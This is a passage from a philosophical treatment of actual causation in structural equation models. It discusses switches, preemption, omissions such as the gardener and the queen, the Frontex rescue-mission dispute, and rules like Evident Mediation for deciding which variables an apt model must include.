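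This answer is open to question because Suzy's throw needs favourable conditions too, as her rock hits only if no gust of wind carries it away. Let H be 1 if the air is steady and G be 1 if Billy is ready, and let L now mean that her rock hits. Billy reacts to whether she throws, so he does nothing if she throws and the wind takes her rock. The equations and values are again the same as in the railway example, so Suzy's throw no longer counts as a cause of the shattering under Andreas and Günther's definition, although we only mentioned the wind.

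Lee and Bareinboim's definition gives the same result. They discuss an electronic selector that passes on one of two inputs depending on a control signal, with both inputs actually on. Substituting L and R into the equation for Z gives the selector's equation. They reject the control signal as a cause because each of its settings meets the first two conditions, and Suzy's throw does not qualify as a cause for the same reason.

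Late preemption avoids this problem because Billy throws regardless. His rock still hits if the wind carries Suzy's away, so the equations differ. Suzy's throw remains a cause under both definitions.

The train's approach also has a counterpart in the window case. Suppose the window had a steel shutter that was open. If the shutter had been closed, neither child's rock could have hit the window, just as neither track could have carried the train if it had never come. If we include the shutter as a variable and take Billy's readiness for granted, we get the railway model with T.

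All four models in the following table are therefore accurate for both stories. Each entry is the verdict on X, which is the switch in one story and Suzy's throw in the other.

| Test | No condition listed | Train approaches, or shutter open | Right track clear, or Billy ready | Both tracks clear, or air steady and Billy ready |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict, wide and modified | Cause | Cause | Cause | Cause |
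| All-routes | Not a cause | Not a cause | Cause | Cause |
| Andreas and Günther, 2022 | Not a cause | Not a cause | Cause | Not a cause |
| Lee and Bareinboim | Not a cause | Not a cause | Cause | Not a cause |

The recent definitions give the popular verdicts when we use the second column for the railway and the third for the window, and the opposite verdicts when we swap the columns. Listing all the conditions together does not help, because both stories have a shared condition and one for each side. A rule about which variables to include would have to explain why the train belongs in one model but the shutter does not belong in the other.

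Gallow appeals to defaults instead, as Andreas and Günther's latest definitions do. In Gallow's network of neurons, A's signal can reach E through either B or D. The switch, C, keeps a neuron F silent, which sends the signal through B. If F had fired, the signal would have gone through D. Gallow's rule concerns chains of dependence that branch and rejoin. Where the branches could affect the outcome in competing ways, the chain carries causation only if the variables at the branching and the rejoining both depart from their defaults. F is silent, which is its default, so C's firing does not cause E to fire. In early preemption, the branching starts with the preempting neuron, which fires, so that neuron is a cause.

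In the railway case, both tracks branch directly from the switch, and the result depends on how we describe X. If X is the engineer's act of pulling a lever, and pulling it departs from the default as throwing a rock does, then her act is a cause of the arrival under the rule. If X is only the position of the switch, and neither position departs from the default, then X is not a cause under the rule, which matches the popular judgment.

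### Accepting the switch as a cause

Some philosophers accept that a switch can be a cause. Lewis's principle that a cause of a cause is always a cause implies this, since the switch caused the train to run on the left track, and running there caused it to arrive. Halpern and Pearl accept that the switch is a cause in the two-variable model.

L. A. Paul and Hall come close to counting a switch as a cause when they discuss an omission. In their example, a neuron fails to interrupt a signal, and the signal goes on to make another neuron fire. Had the first neuron fired, the signal would have reached its target by another path. Paul and Hall suggest that the failure to interrupt is among the causes of the second firing. Gallow replies that this network is a switch in its other position, and denies that either position is a cause. Anyone who agrees with Paul and Hall about the omission but denies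 that operating an ordinary switch is a cause has to explain why leaving the switch alone is different.

Another argument does not rely on any general principle about chains. Suppose a fallen tree had blocked the right track. The train would then have arrived only because the engineer sent it left, so her act would clearly have been a cause. Without the tree, the engineer does the same thing and the train takes the same route. It seems odd that her act should stop being a cause of the arrival because a track the train never used is clear.

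People accept this reasoning in Suzy's case. If Billy had been at home, her throw would clearly have caused the shattering, and having him stand idly by does not change that. Many of them resist the same reasoning in the railway case. The difference does not seem to be that Suzy supplies the force that breaks the glass while the engineer adds nothing to the motion of a train that is already moving, because people readily call the engineer's act a cause when the tree is there, and she adds nothing to the train's motion then either.

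## The gardener and the queen who both failed to water the flowers

A gardener whose job is to water some flowers doesn't water them one hot week, and they die. They would have lived if either he or the Queen of England had watered them. People say the flowers died because the gardener failed to water them, but hardly anyone says the same about the queen.

If the gardener's inaction caused the flowers to die, this is causation by omission. Let G be 1 if the gardener waters the flowers, Q be 1 if the queen waters them, and F be 1 if they live. Watering by either person is enough, so

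F = max(G, Q)

and all three variables are actually 0. If we set G to 1, F becomes 1, and the same happens if we set Q to 1. The lawyer's "but for" test therefore already counts the queen's omission as a cause. The strict test, the wide test and the modified definition agree with it. In the rock and railway cases one could blame a wrong verdict on what a test holds fixed, but here there is no need to hold anything fixed.

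### A model that matches itself

Swapping G and Q throughout the model gives F = max(Q, G), which is the same equation, and both actual values are still 0. The model is therefore isomorphic to itself with the two people exchanged, so any test that uses only the model must give both omissions the same verdict. Fischer points out in *Causation and the Problem of Disagreement* that this symmetry is within one model, whereas the usual examples compare two.

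The queen is one of many people who didn't water the flowers. If the model has a variable for everyone in the world, then F is the maximum of several billion zeros, and we can exchange any two people without changing the model. *Cause by Omission and Norm* (Henne, Pinillos and De Brigard, 2016) describes a woman, Mary, who agrees to water a friend's plant and doesn't. If her failure caused the plant to die, they ask, why didn't George Bush's? Peter Menzies called this the problem of profligate causes.

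A general view about whether omissions are causes doesn't separate the gardener from the queen. Beebee and Michael Moore hold that omissions are never causes, so neither the gardener's failure to water the flowers nor the queen's caused them to die. If omissions are genuine causes, as Lewis and Schaffer hold, then everyone who failed to water the flowers caused them to die. Beebee adds that people who call an omission a cause are confusing causing with explaining, but "the flowers died because the queen didn't water them" is just as odd when read as an explanation.

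The three-variable model of late preemption had the same symmetry between Suzy and Billy, and adding a variable for whether Billy's rock hits the window removed that symmetry. Which rock hit the glass is a physical fact, but there is no similar fact about whose water failed to reach the soil. McDonald doesn't offer the rule about required variables as a solution for omissions, and notes that Blanchard and Schaffer use a separate principle for omissions.

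### A route, a contract and a habit

Perhaps the difference is that the gardener was beside the flower bed and the queen was in a palace a hundred miles away. Let A be 1 if the queen can reach the garden in time and K be 1 if she decides to water the flowers. Then

Q = min(A, K)

and both A and K are 0. If she had decided to water the flowers, she couldn't have got there, and they would have died anyway. So their death doesn't depend on her decision, though it does depend on the gardener's. This breaks the symmetry by structure alone.

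But it doesn't fully clear the queen. The flowers would have lived if she had watered them, so her not watering them is a cause even if her not deciding to water them isn't. Under the wide test, we can also set A to 1, because that changes nothing else while K is 0, and the flowers' death then depends on her decision too. Under the modified definition, A and K form a smallest set, so her not deciding to water the flowers is part of a cause.

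Distance also fails to predict whom people blame. Suppose the flowers grow outside the palace and the queen walks past them every morning. She could water them as easily as the gardener could, but people would presumably still blame only him. If the gardener had instead gone to the seaside when he should have been at work, he would have been as far from the flowers as the queen was in the first story, and people would blame him no less.

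Adding a contract to the model looks more promising. Let C be 1 if the gardener has a contract to water the flowers and M be 1 if he remembers his commitments that week. He waters the flowers only if both are 1, so G = min(C, M). He has the contract and forgets it, so C = 1 and M = 0. The model is no longer symmetric, since G depends on two other variables and Q depends on none.

But the queen also has commitments. Let E be 1 if watering the flowers is one of them and R be 1 if she remembers her commitments that week, so that Q = min(E, R). Nobody has asked her to water the flowers, so E = 0, but she has an excellent memory, so R = 1.

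| | Gardener | Queen |
|---|---|---|
| Has a commitment to water the flowers | C = 1 | E = 0 |
| Remembers commitments | M = 0 | R = 1 |
| Waters the flowers | G = 0 | Q = 0 |

The model is symmetric again, since exchanging C with R, M with E, and G with Q leaves every equation and value the same. Each person needed two conditions to water the flowers, and each lacked one. Under the tests, the gardener's forgetting is a cause of the death, and so, for the same reason, is the fact that nobody had engaged the queen.

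People don't treat a missing royal engagement like a forgotten job. They care about the contract because it obliged the gardener to water the flowers. The equations include only its effect on what he does, and this week the contract had no effect. A test could treat C differently because it stands for a duty, but the test would then be using a norm.

The gardener's habits raise the same issue. Suppose he has watered the flowers every day for years. If his past watering influences what he does today, a variable for it takes the same place in the model as C. If it has no influence, no arrow connects it to anything. Either way, the habit affects our judgment because it makes watering normal *for him*. This norm is statistical, so it may trouble someone who thinks causation is objective less than a duty would. *Graded Causation and Defaults* grants that statistical norms are arguably objective.

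Habits and duties can conflict, though. Jonathan Livengood asked Halpern and Hitchcock about a neighbour who has agreed to water some flowers but is so unreliable that nobody expects it to happen. Could people escape responsibility by becoming known for negligence? Halpern and Hitchcock's hunch is that the neighbour may be just as culpable, but that people will shift some of the causal responsibility to the homeowner for choosing someone so unreliable.

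Sarah McGrath includes the norm in the definition of causation. On her account, as Henne and colleagues present it, an omission causes an outcome if and only if both occur and the omitted act is a "normal would-be preventer" of the outcome. Only the gardener would normally keep the flowers alive by watering them, so only the gardener's omission caused their death. If two gardeners had promised to water the flowers and neither did, both omissions would be causes.

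### Leaving the queen out

Instead of adding a variable, Blanchard and Schaffer remove one. They hold that a model should not give a variable any value that we are unwilling to take seriously. In a passage that Fischer quotes, they write that we "just can't imagine the queen stooping to the job". If Q = 1 is not a serious possibility, then Q doesn't belong in the model, which shrinks to

F = G

with both variables at 0. The gardener's omission is a cause. The queen's is not, because no apt model includes the possibility of her watering the flowers.

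Blanchard and Schaffer's rule has support beyond the case of the queen. McDonald, in *Causal Models and Metaphysics*, lists several other authors who accept some version of it, though it remains controversial. It also helps with choosing a variable's values, which must cover all the alternatives. A variable for the colour of a bell pepper, for example, would need a value for blue if every colour counted as an alternative. If only serious possibilities count, it needs values only for the colours that peppers actually come in.

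In the garden, however, applying the rule means choosing between two equally accurate models. F = G leaves out the queen and F = Q leaves out the gardener, and each is accurate because the person it leaves out did not water the flowers. The two models are isomorphic, so the original symmetry reappears between the two ways of simplifying the model, and the choice between them depends entirely on what "serious" means.

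If it means "easy to imagine", the rule gives some wrong answers. We can easily imagine a passer-by with a full watering can watering the flowers, so she stays in the model and her omission counts as a cause of their death. But if the gardener is so idle that nobody can imagine him watering anything, the rule removes him from the model, and his omission no longer counts as a cause. Replacing ease of imagination with probability would not help much, since the idle gardener may be less likely than the passer-by to water the flowers.

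The rule could handle both cases if having a duty to do something made doing it a serious possibility. Some evidence suggests that duties affect people's judgments in this way. When Henne and colleagues asked about a woman who failed to oil a machine that then broke down, 21% of participants called her omission a cause if nobody expected her to oil it, and 92% did if she was the official backup. She could have oiled the machine in either story. A defender of the rule can say that her oiling it was a more serious possibility when she was the backup, but then which possibilities count as serious depends on a norm.

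Blanchard and Schaffer object to defaults partly because ideas of normality are unclear and may conflict, so theorists can choose whichever defaults give the result they want. They also think norms bias people's causal judgments and are no part of the concept of causation. Fischer's main criticism is that their own rule relies on similar ideas of normality and builds them into the model itself. Suppose someone has the eccentric belief that watering the flowers is the queen's job and that the gardener is not supposed to touch them. Under the rule, this person should leave out the gardener and use F = Q. The belief then determines which dependences appear in the model, as well as which of them count as causation. If the notion of normality is unclear, Fischer would rather confine it to the defaults.

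Realists hold that what causes what does not depend on human minds or language. According to McDonald, a realist who accepts the rule therefore needs a mind-independent account of which possibilities are serious. Others can give up realism about actual causation and keep it for the underlying structure of dependence.

Blanchard and Schaffer could answer that every modeller has to ignore some possibilities, so the choice of variables will still depend on judgments about what is worth considering, even if we add defaults. Fischer accepts that norms affect this choice, but thinks they affect causal claims more, because a model can include many factors that a causal claim leaves out. Keeping Q in the model also makes a practical difference, because the eccentric and the rest of us can then agree that F = max(G, Q) and see that we disagree only about whose job it is to water the flowers.

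### The neighbour and the hot weather

Removing a variable is less tempting in a version by Halpern and Hitchcock. A homeowner is away on holiday, the weather is hot and dry, the next-door neighbour does not water her flowers, and they die. Let H be 1 if the weather is hot, W be 1 if the neighbour waters the flowers, and D be 1 if they die. Then

D = min(H, 1 − W)

with H = 1, W = 0 and D = 1. The flowers would have lived in cooler weather, and they would have lived if the neighbour had watered them. This is the model of the gardener and the queen with new labels, so no test that uses only the model can separate the weather from the neighbour. But cool weather is a serious possibility, and so is a neighbour with a hose.

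Philosophers who disagree about omissions also disagree about this case. Beebee and Moore can say that the weather killed the flowers and the neighbour did not, while Lewis and Schaffer must also count as causes the omissions of all the neighbours whom nobody had asked. For McGrath, the verdict depends on whether the neighbour was supposed to water the flowers, perhaps because she had promised to or because the two households had a standing agreement. Halpern and Hitchcock add that people might also blame a neighbour who saw the flowers wilting and could easily have saved them, but would not blame her if she was out of town too.

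All of these philosophers can accept the same equation and still disagree about causes. This is the problem of disagreement, which Halpern and Hitchcock consider deeper than the problem of isomorphism. Their rankings of normality can represent each position. Someone who thinks omissions are never causes, for example, ranks not acting as more normal than acting. Halpern and Hitchcock note that this view runs into difficulty because it isn't always clear what counts as an omission. An action hero who survives poison gas by holding her breath could be described as doing something or as merely not breathing.

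Fischer distinguishes two readings of the problem. On the *descriptive* reading, it is about how people actually reason, and the claim is that people who share a causal model still disagree about causes. Fischer doubts this, and particularly doubts that Moore rejects omissions as causes because he finds them normal. Not acting can be quite abnormal, since people breathe more often than they don't and the law often requires us to help someone in danger. Moore's reasons concern what kind of thing a cause can be.

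Fischer also argues that anyone who regarded omissions as always normal, and so never as causes, would find it far-fetched that the neighbour's omission was a cause. By the rule about serious possibilities, this person should leave W out of the model, so the two sides would not share a model. This argument seems weaker, because one can be certain that omissions are never causes and still take seriously the possibility that the neighbour waters the flowers. Moore can accept that the flowers would then have lived. At least among philosophers, then, it is plausible that people agree about the model and disagree about the cause.

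On the *prescriptive* reading, the problem is about how people *should* represent a disagreement. Fischer advises including every variable that either side considers relevant and using defaults for the normative differences, because leaving out a variable is ambiguous. If someone's model of the flowers has no variable for the neighbour, they may believe that watering would not have saved the flowers, or they may think that nobody could have expected the neighbour to do it. The first belief is about what depends on what, and one could test it by watering flowers in the same condition.

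### Rescue ships and deaths at sea

Fischer applies this advice to a political dispute. More migrants died crossing the central Mediterranean in 2016 than in 2015. Frontex, the European Union's border agency, argued in a 2017 report that search and rescue missions close to Libya, both official and charity-run, had contributed to the rise. It said smugglers could send people out in overloaded and unseaworthy boats because they expected a rescue ship to find the boats, and that stories of safe arrivals encouraged others to try.

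In Fischer's model of the argument, S stands for the presence of rescue missions, C for the number and riskiness of crossings, and D for the number of deaths. S increases C, and C increases D, but S also reduces D directly, because the missions save people. This resembles the short circuits in which one event both creates a threat and removes it, except that here the two effects need not cancel. Frontex's report doesn't give enough detail to write exact equations. The missions raised the number of deaths overall only if they caused more deaths through C than they prevented directly.

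Charles Heller and Lorenzo Pezzani replied for Forensic Oceanography, a research group at Goldsmiths, University of London. They disputed the influence of S on C and pointed to other influences on the crossings, including a shortage of seaworthy boats and the conduct of Libyan militias and the Libyan coast guard. They also disagreed with Frontex about the baseline. Frontex treated the charities' missions as something new that might explain a change, whereas Heller and Pezzani treated rescue at sea as normal. In their account, European states had pulled back from rescue at sea at the end of 2014, a record number of people had died, and charities had stepped in to fill the gap.

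The influence of S on C is an empirical question, but it is hard to settle because nobody can withdraw the rescue ships just to see what happens. Frontex relied on the fact that both the charities' activity and the risk of the crossings increased from 2015 to 2016. This supports Frontex's conclusion only if the other influences on C stayed the same, an assumption that is easy to miss when the model leaves those influences out. If the model included a variable for them, Frontex would have to show that they did not account for the increase in risk.

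This part of the clarification comes from adding a variable and needs no defaults. If Heller and Pezzani are right that S does not affect C, the missions only saved lives, and no choice of defaults could make them a cause of the additional deaths. If Frontex is right that S does affect C, defaults become useful, because the two sides could then agree on every dependence and still disagree about the cause. People's willingness to risk the crossing also depends on conditions in their home countries, their hopes of a better life in Europe and the lack of a safer route. Someone who regards rescue at sea as a legal and moral duty will take the missions for granted and may blame the lack of a safer route, while someone who regards the missions as optional may blame them instead.

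Fischer's argument supports using defaults to keep such disagreements clear. It does not show that causation itself depends on norms, and a realist could use defaults this way while holding that at most one side is right about the cause.

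## Rules for which variables a model must contain

Adding a variable for whether Billy's rock hits the window gives the right verdict on his late throw, and adding one for neutralisation does the same for the antidote in a clean cup. But in both cases people knew which verdict they wanted before they chose the variable. The charge of ad hoc modelling is that no case can count against a test if we may add variables until it gives the verdict we want and then call the model apt.

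A theorem of Halpern's gives the charge some support. Halpern and Pearl had revised their definition because, under the original, loading a gun that nobody fired counted as a cause of a prisoner's death. The theorem implies that they could have kept the original. Whenever something is a cause under the original definition but not under the revised one, we can add variables to the model so that it is no longer a cause under the original either, without changing the truth value of any counterfactual about the old variables.

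Each new variable in the proof is 1 exactly when the candidate cause and the off-route variables have the values that led to the unwanted verdict. In the prisoner example, those values are that A loads the first gun, B fires it, and C does not shoot. A sensible modeller would instead use a variable for a bullet leaving the first gun, which is 1 whenever A loads and B fires. The constructed variable is 0 if C also shoots, although C has no influence on that gun. Both variables give the wanted verdict, but Halpern calls the constructed one unnatural and doubts that a natural one always exists.

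A rule must determine which events belong in a model before anyone checks which causal judgment the model gives. Requiring only that an added variable preserve the original model's counterfactuals is not enough.

### Essential Structure

Hitchcock suggested in 2007 that a model must contain "enough events to capture the essential structure of the situation being modelled", and Blanchard and Schaffer adopted this rule. McDonald calls it Essential Structure. Blanchard and Schaffer use it to reject the three-variable model of the coffee, which leaves out whether the antidote neutralises any poison.

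It is unclear what counts as "essential". The king's coffee also cools on its way to the table, and nobody thinks the model needs a variable for that. If neutralisation is essential because it bears on whether the antidote saved the king, we have relied on the judgment that the model should explain. Blanchard and Schaffer admit that their rule, "don't use impoverished models", is vague. They would accept any constraint that served the same purpose, and McDonald tries to supply one.

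### Full and partial mediation

A variable Y *mediates* between X and Z if X appears in the equation for Y and Y appears in the equation for Z. For example, pulling a gun's trigger makes the hammer drop, which makes the gun fire, so the hammer's drop mediates between the pull and the firing. McDonald's rule depends on what happens to X in the equation for Z once we add Y to the model.

| Added variable | Before | After |
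|---|---|---|
| W: Suzy's rock hits (Billy is not there) | Z = X | W = X, Z = W |
| N: the antidote neutralises poison | Z = max(X, Y) | N = min(1 − X, Y), Z = max(X, N) |

In the first row, W takes the place of X. Once we know whether the rock hits, whether Suzy threw it makes no further difference. W *fully mediates* between X and Z, and McDonald thinks we can safely leave such variables out. We have to leave most of them out anyway, because a model is finite and there are presumably infinitely many moments between a throw and a shattering.

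In the second row, X stays in the equation for Z alongside N. The assassin's restraint affects the king's survival both through neutralisation and by keeping the cup clean, so N *partially mediates* between X and Z.

McDonald treats partial mediators differently because they reveal a kind of dependence that is otherwise hidden. When Billy stands by as a backup, the shattering depends on Suzy's throw only if we hold fixed that Billy does not throw, and his not throwing depends on her throw. McDonald calls this *de facto* dependence, and the event we hold fixed an anchoring event. Still air is not an anchoring event, because the air would be still whether or not she threw. The route tests handle backups by separating the variables on a route from those off it, which they cannot do if the model has merged two routes into one. This argument for including partial mediators does not rely on a verdict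 about any particular case, so it answers the ad hoc charge.

Under the Evident Mediation rule, an apt model includes every event whose variable, if added, would partially mediate between two variables already in the model and leave the model accurate.

1. Write down an accurate model and fix what each variable means.
2. Think of an event that the model omits, and write out the equations with that event alone added.
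3. If the new model is inaccurate, or is accurate only if an old variable changes its meaning, leave the event out.
4. If the new variable partially mediates between two old ones, keep it. If it fully mediates or does not mediate at all, it is optional.
5. Repeat with the new model until no omitted event qualifies.

The repetition matters because adding one variable can make another necessary. Suppose the bodyguard added no antidote, and the model contains only the assassin's restraint (X) and the king's survival (Z), so that Z = X. Nothing would be neutralised whatever the assassin did, so a variable for neutralisation would not depend on X, and the rule does not require one. If we add a variable for the bodyguard, the model includes the possibility that the cup contains antidote. Neutralisation then depends on both people, so the rule requires a variable for it.

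### Billy's throw or Suzy's rock

The order in which we think of events also matters, and this causes a problem that McDonald does not discuss. Take the story where Billy throws only if Suzy does not, and start with only her throw X and the shattering Z. The window shatters whatever she does, so Z is always 1. If we think of Billy's throw first, we get

Y = 1 − X
Z = max(X, Y)

Y partially mediates, so we keep it in the model. Her throw is then a cause under the strict test, the wide test and the modified definition, as McDonald intends.

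But suppose we think first of Suzy's rock in flight, F. The window survives only if she throws and her rock somehow fails to fly, because Billy sees her throw and does nothing. The equations are

F = X
Z = max(1 − X, F)

F partially mediates, so we keep it. Adding Billy's throw, Y, gives the equations Y = 1 − X and Z = max(Y, F). X no longer appears in the equation for Z, so Y fully mediates and is optional. We may therefore stop at the model with X, F and Z, in which her throw is not a cause under any of the three tests. Without her throw, the window still shatters if we hold F at 1, and Billy breaks it if we let F respond.

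McDonald also states the rule as a requirement to include the anchoring event wherever there is *de facto* dependence. Billy's not throwing is an anchoring event, so this version would require Y. The two versions therefore conflict, although McDonald treats them as equivalent.

McDonald could reply that the wide test requires only one apt model in which Suzy's throw passes, and the model with Billy's throw is one. But the same policy has an unwelcome result when an assassin's poisoning prompts a bodyguard to add antidote. The poisoning is a cause of the victim's survival in a model that includes a variable for poison in the cup, even if we also include neutralisation, but not in a model without that variable. The variable fully mediates, so the rule permits it. Since one apt model is enough, the policy implies that the poisoning caused the victim to survive, which most people deny.

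### Blocked balls and rocks that pull

McDonald defends the rule against the objection that it requires too many variables. Striking the cue ball sends the 8-ball into the corner pocket only if nothing blocks the cue ball and it does not explode, dissolve or vanish, so the objection is that a model would need a variable for each of these conditions. McDonald answers that if nothing on the table could block the cue ball, it goes unblocked whether or not anyone strikes it. Blocking then does not depend on the strike, so a variable for it would not mediate between the strike and the 8-ball's going in. If the model already contained a variable for a blocking device, the rule would require another for whether the device blocks the ball.

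This keeps models short, but it leaves an important choice to the modeller. The presence of a device does not depend on anything else in the model, so the rule never requires a variable for it. The same is true of Billy's readiness, an open steel shutter and a second assassin who stays at home. Verdicts under the all-routes test and the recent definitions changed when we added variables of this sort.

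Another objection is that no finite model could satisfy the rule. Suppose Billy's rock exerts a gravitational pull that keeps Suzy's rock on course. The rocks influence each other at every moment, so the model might seem to need infinitely many variables. McDonald replies that capturing the pull would take at least two new variables, such as one for the position of each rock, whereas the rule only covers adding one variable at a time. Putting both positions into a single variable does not defeat this reply. If that variable described the state of both rocks completely, it would replace the throws in all the later equations, so it would fully mediate and the rule would not require it.

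Even without gravity, we have to apply the rule by adding one variable at a time and then checking again. In the model with only Suzy's throw and the shattering, a variable for her rock at *any* moment of its flight would partially mediate, so we would never finish if we had to add them all at once. Once we add one, the others fully mediate and the rule no longer requires them, so the result depends on where we start.

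McDonald still worries that we may not notice when a partial mediator is missing, and suggests looking for an obvious omission and checking whether the model reproduces our intuitions. Checking against intuitions sounds circular, since the model should explain them. McDonald answers that even if we use intuition to find out whether a model satisfies the rule, whether it does depends only on which events there are and what depends on what. Someone whose intuition conflicts with the model must then identify the missing variable.

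That demand is fair in the coffee case, where one can point to a chemical reaction. It is less fair to someone who judges that C's firing did nothing in a short circuit made up only of neurons, because the description may include no further event to find. The method also makes it easy to look for missing variables, such as a partial mediator, only when we disagree with the model's verdict.

### Two stories about one lamp

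Halpern argues that when a model gives a strange verdict, it often fits two different stories. Weslake describes a lamp with three switches, A, B and C, that can each be set to −1, 0 or 1. The lamp lights if at least two switches are in the same position. Suppose A is at 1 and B and C are at −1, so the lamp is on. A's position seems irrelevant, but it counts as a cause under the wide test. The test allows us to move B to 1, and the lamp is then on only because A matches B.

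Suppose instead that the lamp lights if at least one of the three positions has no switch in it. With three switches and three positions, this happens exactly when at least two switches match, so the equation is the same. But A's position now seems relevant, since the lamp is on because no switch, including A, is at 0. Halpern finds it more reasonable to call A's position a cause in this story. The two stories are therefore another isomorphic pair with different verdicts.

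Halpern distinguishes the two stories by adding three variables to each model, one for each position. In the matching story, each variable records whether at least two switches are in its position. In the actual case, only the variable for −1 is 1. Moving B to 1 would change that variable to 0, so the wide test no longer permits the move, and A's position is not a cause. In the other story, each variable records whether its position is empty, and in the actual case only the variable for 0 is 1. If we hold the other two variables at 0 and move A to 0, no position counts as empty and the lamp goes out. A's position is therefore a cause even under the strict test.

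These variables describe how the lamp comes to be lit, but Halpern allows that they may not correspond to anything physical. This makes it hard to say which of them Evident Mediation requires. The equations for both sets of variables are true of both lamps, and any of the six variables would partially mediate if added alone, so what the rule requires depends on which variables stand for real events. If one lamp has a separate wire for each matching pair and the other has a sensor for each empty position, it is clear which variables do. If the two stories describe one circuit in different words, the rule must apply to both in the same way, and the difference in judgment comes from the description.

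### Verdicts that keep changing

Blanchard and Schaffer pair Essential Structure with a stability requirement, under which adding variables "should not overturn the causal verdicts". Without a requirement like this, a modeler could stop adding variables as soon as the model gave the verdict they wanted.

Halpern proved that under the repaired Halpern-Pearl definition, adding variables can switch a single event between being a cause and not being one indefinitely, even if each model keeps every counterfactual of the previous one. In the coffee example, a model with only the antidote and the king does not make the antidote a cause, because the king survives whatever the bodyguard does. The antidote becomes a cause if we add the assassin who lost her nerve, and stops being one if we then add neutralisation. Adding a second assassin who also held back makes it a cause again, until we add a variable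 for neutralising the second assassin's poison. We can repeat these two steps for any number of assassins.

Evident Mediation handles this sequence well. Each model in which the antidote is a cause lacks a partial mediator, the neutralisation variable for the latest assassin, so only the models in which the antidote is not a cause are apt. *Actual Causation* (McDonald 2022), which contains an earlier version of the proposal, concedes that missing partial mediators do not explain every unstable model, but argues that the exceptions do not show the rule to be inadequate. The later paper says only that the rule will probably make a separate stability requirement unnecessary. The two models of Suzy's throw count against that prediction, because both satisfy the rule and differ only by an optional variable, yet they give opposite verdicts.

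Halpern's own remedy restricts the test for causation to possibilities at least as normal as what actually happened, and assumes that it is always less normal for an added variable to depart from its equation than to follow it. Under these conditions, adding variables can stop a single event from being a cause, but cannot turn an event that is not a cause into one. A set of events can become a cause as variables are added, but once it has stopped being a cause, it cannot become one again.

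Halpern admits that the second assumption is strong, and it would also rule out a change of verdict that nearly everyone wants. In the model with only Suzy's throw and the shattering, her throw is not a cause. Adding Billy's throw makes hers a cause, but only because we suppose that neither child throws, which violates the equation for Billy. If neither child throwing counted as less normal than what happened, her throw would never become a cause. Halpern remarks that it does not seem so abnormal for neither child to throw. That is plausible, but then the assumption fails for Billy's throw and does not guarantee stability here.

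### Variables that should make no difference

Gallow puts the requirement on the theory of causation instead of on the model. On this view, a theory should give the same verdict on whether C caused E in every correct model that contains them both. Gallow argues that removing an *inessential* variable from a correct model always leaves a correct one, but does not try to say which models are correct.

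- A variable that nothing else in the model influences is inessential if we can replace it with its actual value and each remaining equation can still produce every value of its variable. Oxygen is inessential to whether striking a match lights it, provided the room has oxygen.
- An intermediate variable is inessential if only one variable feeds into it, it feeds into at most one other, and there is no direct influence between those two. Removing it must also leave equations that can produce all their values.

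Gallow uses neurons to show what this means for early preemption, but the rocks can illustrate it too. The first model includes Billy's readiness, his throw and Suzy's rock in flight. His readiness is inessential, because we can take it for granted. Without it, Billy's throw depends only on Suzy's, so his throw is inessential too. Removing it leaves F = X and Z = max(1 − X, F), the same model that we reached by thinking of her rock first. A theory that gives the same verdict in all of these models therefore cannot explain why Suzy's throw is a cause the way our three tests do, by holding Billy's throw fixed.

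Those equations also fit a case in which a poisoning prompts a bodyguard to add an antidote. A stable test that uses only the model must then give Suzy's throw and the poisoning the same verdict. Stability therefore makes isomorphic pairs harder to separate, because a stable test can't rely on inessential variables. Gallow accepts this and adds default values to the model.

The case of the gardener and the queen is a simpler example of the same point. Neither watered the flowers, so each one's variable is inessential. Model invariance requires the same verdict on the queen's omission whether or not the gardener is in the model, but it doesn't justify treating her differently from him.

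### When two models are equivalent

To require stability, we must also say which models should agree. In *Equivalent Causal Models*, Beckers (2020) compares models by the variables they share and requires two kinds of agreement. Models are *structurally* equivalent if the same changes in value can lead to the same other changes through some series of steps, both in general and in the actual situation. They are *functionally* equivalent if the same combinations of values are sufficient for the same results. A combination is directly sufficient for a result if it guarantees that result whatever values the other variables take, and sufficient if a chain of such guarantees leads from it to the result.

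Under Beckers's definition, adding a variable for Billy's rock hitting the window may change a verdict because it changes whether his throw is sufficient for the window to shatter. His throw is sufficient in the three-variable model but not in the larger one, where it doesn't guarantee that his rock hits, since Suzy's may get there first. The two models agree on every counterfactual about the throws and the window, but they are not equivalent. Beckers uses a more abstract example of the same form to show that such agreement is too weak a standard for equivalence.

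Beckers and McDonald disagree about some other cases. Suppose opening a valve sends one litre of water into a tank directly and another litre through a side pipe. Let C be 1 if the valve opens, A be 1 if the side pipe carries water, and E be the number of litres that arrive. Then A = C and E = A + C. Without A, the equation is E = 2C. Beckers treats models of this form as equivalent, because the number of routes between two variables is not essential. But the smaller model is not apt under Evident Mediation, because A partially mediates between C and E. In both models, opening the valve causes the tank to fill, so Evident Mediation here requires a variable that makes no difference to the verdict.

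Beckers thinks a good definition of actual causation should yield the same verdict for equivalent models, and notes that removing one of Gallow's inessential variables always leaves an equivalent model. So a definition that met Beckers's standard would also have to yield the same verdict for Suzy's throw and the poisoning, unless it used defaults as well.

### Accurate relative to what could have happened

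All these rules assume that we can tell whether a model is accurate. McDonald argues in *Apt Causal Models and the Relativity of Actual Causation* that accuracy depends on which background possibilities we allow. Alice is a pigeon who pecks only at scarlet things and lives in the yard of a factory that makes only scarlet and cyan paint chips. She sees a scarlet chip and pecks. Let X be 1 if the chip is red and Y be 1 if she pecks, with Y = X. If we take the factory's output for granted, every red chip is scarlet and the model is accurate. If the chip could have been any colour, it could have been crimson, and Alice would not have pecked. The model then implies the false counterfactual that she would have pecked at any red chip.

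The range of possibilities also affects how many variables we need. McDonald describes a switch that lights one lamp when it is up and another when it is down. A single piece of wire can complete only one circuit at a time. If we assume there is only one wire, the lamps cannot both be on, and one variable must represent them both. If there could have been a second wire, each lamp needs its own variable.

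McDonald concludes that causation is relative in the same way. The chip's being red caused Alice to peck, given how the factory works, but not given every colour a chip could have had. On this view, people choose which possibilities to consider, but they don't choose what causes what given those possibilities. McDonald keeps causation independent of minds by giving up the idea that each situation has a single correct causal structure.

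McDonald does not apply this to the railway, but one could. The choice between one track variable and two would then depend on whether we assume that the train runs on exactly one track, and people who disagree about the switch might be considering different possibilities. But in early preemption we could equally assume that exactly one of the children throws, and then Suzy's throw would not be a cause. The relativist still has to explain why people consider one range of possibilities for the train and another for the rocks.

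### No guarantee

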